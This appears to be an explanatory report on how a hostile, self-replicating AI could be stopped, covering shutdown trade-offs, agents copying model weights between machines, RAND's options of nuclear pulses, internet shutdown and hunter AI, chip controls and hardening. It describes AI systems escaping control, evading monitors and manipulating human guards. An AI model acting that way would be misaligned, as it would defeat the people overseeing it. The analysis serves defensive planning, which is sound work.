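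Some invented figures show how large the difference might be. Suppose a real incident would do $50 million of damage and a prompt stop would prevent all of it. If pausing an internal test costs $50,000, it is worth pausing whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%. If pausing a public model costs its users $20 million, that chance has to exceed 40%. OpenAI's rule is to stop the activity unless staff can rule out danger in half an hour, which looks about right for a test. The same rule could easily do more harm than good for a model that hospitals depend on, unless the possible damage were far greater than in this example.

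The closest precedent for the hospitals is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike distributed on 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but hospitals postponed operations, and some airlines were still cancelling flights days later. Restoring access to an AI model is easier than repairing millions of crashed computers, but an agent that stops halfway through a job could leave a bank with some payments recorded twice and others not at all. Staff would then have to correct the records by hand.

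Government agencies depend on these models too. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model in the American military's classified systems, and one defence official admitted that removing it would be very painful, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). President Trump wanted Anthropic's products out of the government but gave agencies six months to phase them out (Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*). Users had no notice before the government-ordered shutdown in June. Quartz (2026) quotes security researchers who complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were those that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*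 (2026).

In June, many customers could at least switch to one of Anthropic's older models, though a hospital would want to have tested the replacement beforehand. Developers can also disable only some of a model's abilities. If agents are misusing the internet, the developer can cut off web access, and the model can still read a scan report or draft a letter. Anthropic's October ban on live internet access similarly let the tests continue.

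False alarms also cause harm more gradually. If a monitor halts ten experiments a month for nothing, researchers will push for a higher threshold, and whoever is on call will start to assume that the next alarm is false too. An enemy who learned what sets off the alarm could trigger it on purpose to take a rival country's best model offline on the morning of an attack. For a public model, a developer would be wise to require a second, independent sign of trouble before a full shutdown, and to restrict the suspicious accounts and tools while staff look for one.

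## Could an AI that had spread across the internet be stopped?

Suppose copies of a hostile AI system are running on many computers in many countries. Its developer can't switch them off, because most of the computers belong to other people. With today's tools, nobody could count on removing every copy. If the system needed specialised chips, governments and cloud companies could probably still take away most of its computing power, but only if they acted together and had planned how to do it beforehand.

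No such case is publicly known. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled.

### Could a frontier model spread that far?

AI agents can already copy a model from one computer to another under favourable conditions. In a study published in May 2026 by Palisade Research, an American group, agents broke into a machine, moved a model's files onto it and started a working copy that could attack the next machine. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) points out that switching off one infected computer does not stop the AI once working copies exist elsewhere.

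The researchers had told the agents to make copies, given them the tools, and deliberately filled the target computers with security flaws. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would do this unprompted or could do it against good defences. The break-ins disclosed that summer are some evidence on the second point, because the victims were real companies whose defences nobody had deliberately weakened.

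A model's size is a bigger obstacle. The files in the Palisade study took up about 119 gigabytes. The open-weight model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly 13 times as much. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the Palisade files take about 16 minutes to send and Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours. A company that monitors its network would have a fair chance of noticing the longer transfer. The receiving computer also has to be powerful enough to run the model. According to Northflank, a company that sells hosting for such models, Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's largest-memory AI chips, and its developer recommends 64 or more for a commercial service.

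One expert told Live Science in May that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, because it needs too much computing power. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Copies of such a model's weights would already be all over the world, so a hostile system built on it would not have to escape from a guarded data centre.

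An AI that had spread across the internet would have plenty of computers to run on. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% is equivalent to about 4.4 million H100s. If a hostile AI took over 1% of that, and each copy of it needed the equivalent of 64 H100s, it could run about 680 copies. Each copy can serve many agents at once, so there might be thousands of agents. They would have far less computing power than a large AI company, but enough for a serious hacking campaign.

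A weaker system could run on much cheaper equipment. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true lag could be longer. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found a similar trend in benchmark results for more than 5,000 models. Kimi K3 will not fit on a gaming computer, but a later, smaller model with similar skills might. A system based on that model could hide in millions of homes as well as in data centres.

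*The Closing Window* (2026) says a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster of chips that no government was monitoring. It adds that some self-copying systems might spread widely but be unable to do much harm. It seems plausible that a near-frontier open-weight model could now spread worldwide with help from skilled criminals. This is less plausible for a model acting alone, though the Palisade results suggest that is changing quickly.

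### Nuclear explosions in space

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, complained to Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" for stopping a hostile AI. He examined three of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), choosing measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed the AI posed a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger, because a lesser danger would not justify the damage these measures would cause.

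The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. Vermeer concentrates on the first and fastest part of the pulse, which is the most damaging to electronics. Its electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and beyond a certain size a bigger bomb does little to raise this. A conductor one centimetre long would therefore pick up

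50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts,

which can permanently damage small electronic parts.

Computers indoors would be exposed to a much weaker field. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens it tenfold, to 5,000 volts per metre, which leaves 50 volts across the same centimetre. Brick and concrete give less protection, but still a useful amount. Data centres may be particularly well shielded, so the main targets could be among the hardest to damage. Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much equipment would fail without setting off a real pulse.

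In 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse knocked out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electricity stayed on. The explosion also crippled several satellites. The test is only limited evidence of what a pulse would do today, because modern electronics are more delicate and Hawaii was a long way from the strongest part of the pulse.

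The number of warheads needed is another difficulty. One pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but its field is above 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering an area at that strength would therefore take about one explosion for every 100,000 square kilometres.

| Area to cover | Square kilometres | Explosions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | About 8 million | About 80 |
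| A tenth of the Earth's land | 15 million | 150 |
| All of the Earth's land | 150 million | 1,500 |

Vermeer gives 50 to 100 for the contiguous United States, and 150 as an extreme example. The last row is close to the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the upper atmosphere, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next pulse can work properly. Between explosions, the hostile system could copy itself to surviving computers.

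A slower part of the pulse could cripple power grids. That might cut off the hostile system's electricity, but large data centres usually have backup generators, while most homes and pharmacies do not. People could easily lose more than the AI did, and would then have to fight what was left of it without phones or computers.

Other nuclear powers might also retaliate. To Russia or China, the launches would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and their leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to believe an American explanation about a runaway AI. Advance warning might help, but those governments would have to believe it even though the United States was about to wreck their infrastructure.

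If officials knew that the system was running in a few particular data centres, they could cut off the electricity instead of using nuclear weapons. The pulse therefore makes most sense when nobody knows where the copies are, but that is also when it would take the most warheads and do the most harm to everyone else. Vermeer doubts that it is a viable option, and that doubt seems justified.

### Switching off the internet

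Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the system from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, so it has no central switch.

The internet is made up of about 200,000 separate networks, by Vermeer's count, belonging to phone companies, universities, governments and others. Each network sends its neighbours the addresses it can reach, and networks use this information to direct traffic. A small group of very large networks connects the rest. If all of them stopped passing on this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a definitive list of these large networks, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based outside the United States. The American government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and automatic monitoring systems would probably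 start to reverse such a large change.

The domain name system, which translates the names people remember into the numerical addresses computers use, looks more centralised. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. These four countries are on friendly terms, so they could conceivably agree to shut the servers down together. However, the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store the results of recent lookups. Most lookups would keep working until those stored results expired, and would probably fail after about a day.

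Shutting down the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, might barely affect a hostile AI. People need names because they can't remember long strings of numbers, but software can store the numbers and use them directly. A shutdown could therefore cut off a hospital's staff while the AI agents continued to communicate with each other.

Cutting physical connections would be harder for an AI system to get around, but there are far too many to cut them all. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 internet exchange points, according to the Internet Society, or somewhat over 1,000 by another count that leaves out the smallest. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are in use or planned, carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Losing the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites, private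 cables and direct links between companies would still carry some. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and every country involved would have to agree.

Even a complete shutdown of the internet would leave copies of the AI running on the machines they had already reached. Somebody would still have to find and remove them, and organise that work without the internet. Banks, emergency services and factories would struggle to operate in the meantime. A short shutdown could give a clean-up team useful time if one were ready to start, but otherwise it would mostly harm the people who rely on the internet.

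### Sending AI after AI

The third option is to release software that spreads across the same computers as the hostile system. Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin", which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would multiply and use up computing power so that the hostile system had less. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the system and delete them.

This is the most promising of the three ideas because it could follow the copies wherever they went without wrecking the power grid or stopping everyone's payments. The defenders would also have an advantage in computing power, because a government could give its hunter whole data centres, while a hostile system would have to steal computing time from scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out.

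But a hunter needs many of the same abilities as its target, because it has to break into computers, stay there and adapt when the target fights back. A tightly restricted hunter may lose, but if its makers let it act freely, they may end up with two systems they can't control. The makers of digital vermin could include a way to turn them off after the emergency, but the hostile system might discover it and turn them off sooner.

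A much simpler program caused a similar problem in August 2003. Somebody released Welchia, a computer worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and then installed Microsoft's security patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. A government would presumably check its hunter more carefully, but a worldwide emergency would leave little time for testing.

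The hunter would also have to recognise its target. Developers already use AI to watch for misconduct by other AI, with mixed results. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes tests of Anthropic's monitoring in which 20 of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight every time. Those monitors ran on the developer's own systems, where they could see far more than a hunter could on a stranger's computer. But a hunter looking for copies of one known model would have an easier job than a monitor looking for any kind of sabotage, at least until the model changed its files to disguise itself.

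Foreign governments would have reason to object if the United States sent software to delete the AI from computers in their countries. In April 2021 an American court let the FBI delete malicious software from hundreds of computers in the United States without asking their owners first. No American court can authorise this in China, where officials might see the American software as an attack and try to stop it.

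### Is it true that nothing would work?

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, though he thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two. He suggests combining them, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and keeping nuclear explosions as a last resort. The order matters because the later measures could stop the AI tools from working. The tools would need the internet to reach their targets, and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could damage the data centres they were running on.

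His conclusion seems right for the case he chose, but much of the difficulty comes from requiring one country to act alone, immediately and everywhere. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres and separating networks, though he says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. Those measures deserve more attention than the nuclear ones, because a hostile system that still needs thousands of specialised chips can't run just anywhere.

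In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded many such measures by how ready the technology was in mid-2025. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. "High" means that no technological obstacles remain, and "low" means that there are not even working prototypes. The grades leave out politics, so the table also gives each measure's main weakness in an emergency.

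| Measure | Readiness | Main weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High | Smugglers and resellers may have moved the chips |
| Inspect data centres | High | Too slow unless inspectors already know the sites |
| Restrict or switch off chips at the data centre | High | Needs the operator's help, or its government's |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | Most existing chips can't do it |
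| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low | Most existing chips can't do it |
| Controls on personal computers | Low | Far too many machines and owners |

#### Cutting power to data centres

Shutting down an AI system that is confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, according to Barnett and colleagues. It helps that orders to five American companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power, though some of their data centres are abroad. Orders to the leading AI developers alone would cover much less, because most of that computing power probably goes to other users, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

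The operator would usually have to switch the machines off itself, because backup generators start when the grid fails. A power cut stops a model from running but does not delete its files, so the operator would also have to search or erase the storage before turning the machines back on.

Shutting down whole data centres would also cut off their other customers, and officials might have to close dozens without knowing which ones the system had reached. Switching off only the AI chips and leaving the ordinary servers running would be much better. Operators could do this if they knew in advance which circuits supplied which machines.

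Even if the five companies acted perfectly, 29% of the world's AI computing power would be outside their control, much of it in countries that might not cooperate. China would be the most important of these, and officials in the Robot Insurgency exercise also concluded that they would need its help against a rogue AI. A government might refuse to switch off its data centres to protect its hospitals, or because it suspected that the story was an American attempt to sabotage its AI industry.

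#### Isolating networks

Disconnecting one country or company is far easier than disconnecting the world. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet within hours, mostly by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect, and kept it off for five days. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. A modern economy would lose far more, and a country with many providers would take longer to disconnect.

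Isolation works best for networks the AI has not reached. A water company that can run its pumps by hand could disconnect early and lose little. Once a copy is inside the company's network, cutting the outside link prevents it from receiving help but may leave it in control of the pumps. Officials would therefore have to disconnect the most important networks before they were sure it was necessary, and should expect some false alarms.

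Barnett and colleagues also suggest making it harder for a hostile system to get new resources. Cloud companies, online banks and websites that hire freelancers could check that each new customer is a real person. The authorities could ask the public not to work for the system. These measures would not remove any copies of the system, but if it couldn't rent computers or pay people, it would have to steal everything it needs, which would make it easier to notice.

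The response to Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, shows what such an effort might achieve. Security companies and internet registries in more than 100 countries blocked the web addresses it was supposed to receive orders from, and its makers never got much use out of it, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still infected in 2015. The case suggests that international cooperation is possible. However, a capable AI system could presumably find a new way to communicate, which Conficker could not, so the same effort might achieve less against it.

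#### Controlling the chips

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. If the authorities stopped renewing the licences, the chips would stop working wherever they were. Nobody would need to identify the chips the hostile system was using, which is the hardest part of stopping it.

The proposal would not help soon. Companies have already installed millions of chips without such a lock, and Axios notes that existing versions of the technology would need stronger protection against sophisticated tampering. Countries that make advanced chips would also have to agree to put the lock in all of them. After the United States forced two AI models offline in June 2026, foreign buyers would have good reason to distrust a chip that someone in Washington could disable. Anyone who stole the means of issuing licences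 could keep a hostile system running or switch off everyone else's chips.

All controls on specialised chips become less useful as small models improve. If a dangerous system could run on an ordinary gaming computer, the authorities would have to search millions of homes, and Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether a shutdown would be technically feasible. Their ideas for further research are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulses and cyberweapons, which include two of the options that Vermeer found unattractive.

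A combined response could probably shrink a hostile system a great deal while the most capable models still need large groups of chips, as they do today. It would be much less likely to find every copy, since the weights could sit unused on a disk in a drawer. *The Closing Window* warns that even if only a limited group had received a dangerous model's weights, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult.

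### Resilience and prior planning

If nobody can promise to remove every copy, it makes sense to prepare to live through the attack. Power companies can keep spare parts and practise restarting without the internet, hospitals can keep paper procedures, and banks can store records offline.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should do this for their own benefit. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some accidents are unavoidable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because the effects of a failure spread before anyone understands them. AI agents make such systems faster and more complicated, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life. A country that recovers from them with little loss could gain more from AI than a country that got the best models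 first.

His argument makes it easier to win support for resilience, because a backup that helps after a software failure will also help after an AI attack. A finance ministry is more likely to pay for that than for protection against an event that may never happen. But Jackson is writing mainly about accidents that fall well short of a national catastrophe. A hospital that can cope for a week without computers may not be ready for an opponent that attacks its electricity, its suppliers and the people who keep its paper records at the same time.

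Planning would also make the shutdown measures more useful. Vermeer considered only actions that one country could take alone because negotiations take too long in a crisis. If governments had already agreed on what to do, each could respond in its own territory, and none would have to consider exploding warheads over another country. The agreements would have to cover practical details such as who may order a data centre to shut down, how that person proves the order is genuine, and who pays the operator afterwards.

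*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends setting up dedicated teams and resources before a malicious AI escapes human control. It also proposes studying rogue AI on a realistic but completely disconnected machine. It argues that defenders can't rely on deterrence because an uncontrolled system might not respond to punishment or threats as a government would.

The same paper raises a problem with publishing such plans. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, including discussions of how to detect and stop AI systems, so a hostile system might know the plan. Governments could keep some details secret, such as the locations of backups, but thousands of operators would have to know their own part for the plan to work. It is safer to rely on measures that still work when a hostile system knows about them, such as a pump with a manual valve.

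### Would hardening fail against a much smarter system?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have to obey physics and mathematics. Defenders could use those limits to delay it and make it reveal itself. They don't claim that perfect protection is possible.

A one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Suppose an AI system intercepts six encrypted letters. One possible key turns them into "attack" and another turns them into "defend", and both keys are equally likely. However intelligent the AI system is, it cannot tell which message is right, because the intercepted letters do not contain that information.

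Encryption still has weak points, because somebody has to deliver the key beforehand, and the AI system might read the message on the recipient's computer or trick the recipient into revealing it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that a manipulator can't be sure of success and risks being noticed, particularly if several people have to approve an action. If a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one of three guards, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%), assuming they decide independently. But if all three rely on the same order from their commander, a forged order could have close to a 10% chance of persuading them all, so each guard needs a separate way to check the order.

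*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that many of these safeguards already fail against humans. Air gaps, which keep a computer off every network, did not stop the Stuxnet worm from reaching Iran's centrifuges, and people can be talked into opening a shielded room. The reply adds that there is much to protect, including food, water, self-driving cars and several thousand nuclear weapons. Securing all of it would take years, which the world may not have if AI improves quickly, and a system that invented new kinds of weapons could get around the old defences.

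The objection about human failures is a little too strong. Even Stuxnet's makers, probably two governments, needed somebody to carry it across the air gap. An obstacle that forces an attacker to spend months and depend on a human courier is useful, even if the attacker eventually succeeds. Nobody knows how much of that delay would remain against a system far better than any human at both hacking and persuasion.

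The objection about scale is more serious. A defender has to protect thousands of water plants and power stations, many of them run by small organisations with old equipment, while an attacker can choose the weakest. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that finding security holes is much quicker than fixing them. Defenders could concentrate on the places where failure would kill the most people. The reply also proposes giving fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons and requiring more people to agree before anyone can use them.

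How much hardening would help depends mostly on how capable the hostile system is compared with the AI available to defenders. If an open-weight model several months behind the frontier got loose, defenders would have better models, far more computing power and a good chance of keeping essential services running. If the loose system were the most capable in the world and still improving itself, defenders could not count on any of those advantages. Backups and manual controls would still be worth having, but mainly to slow the system down while people looked for a better way to stop it.
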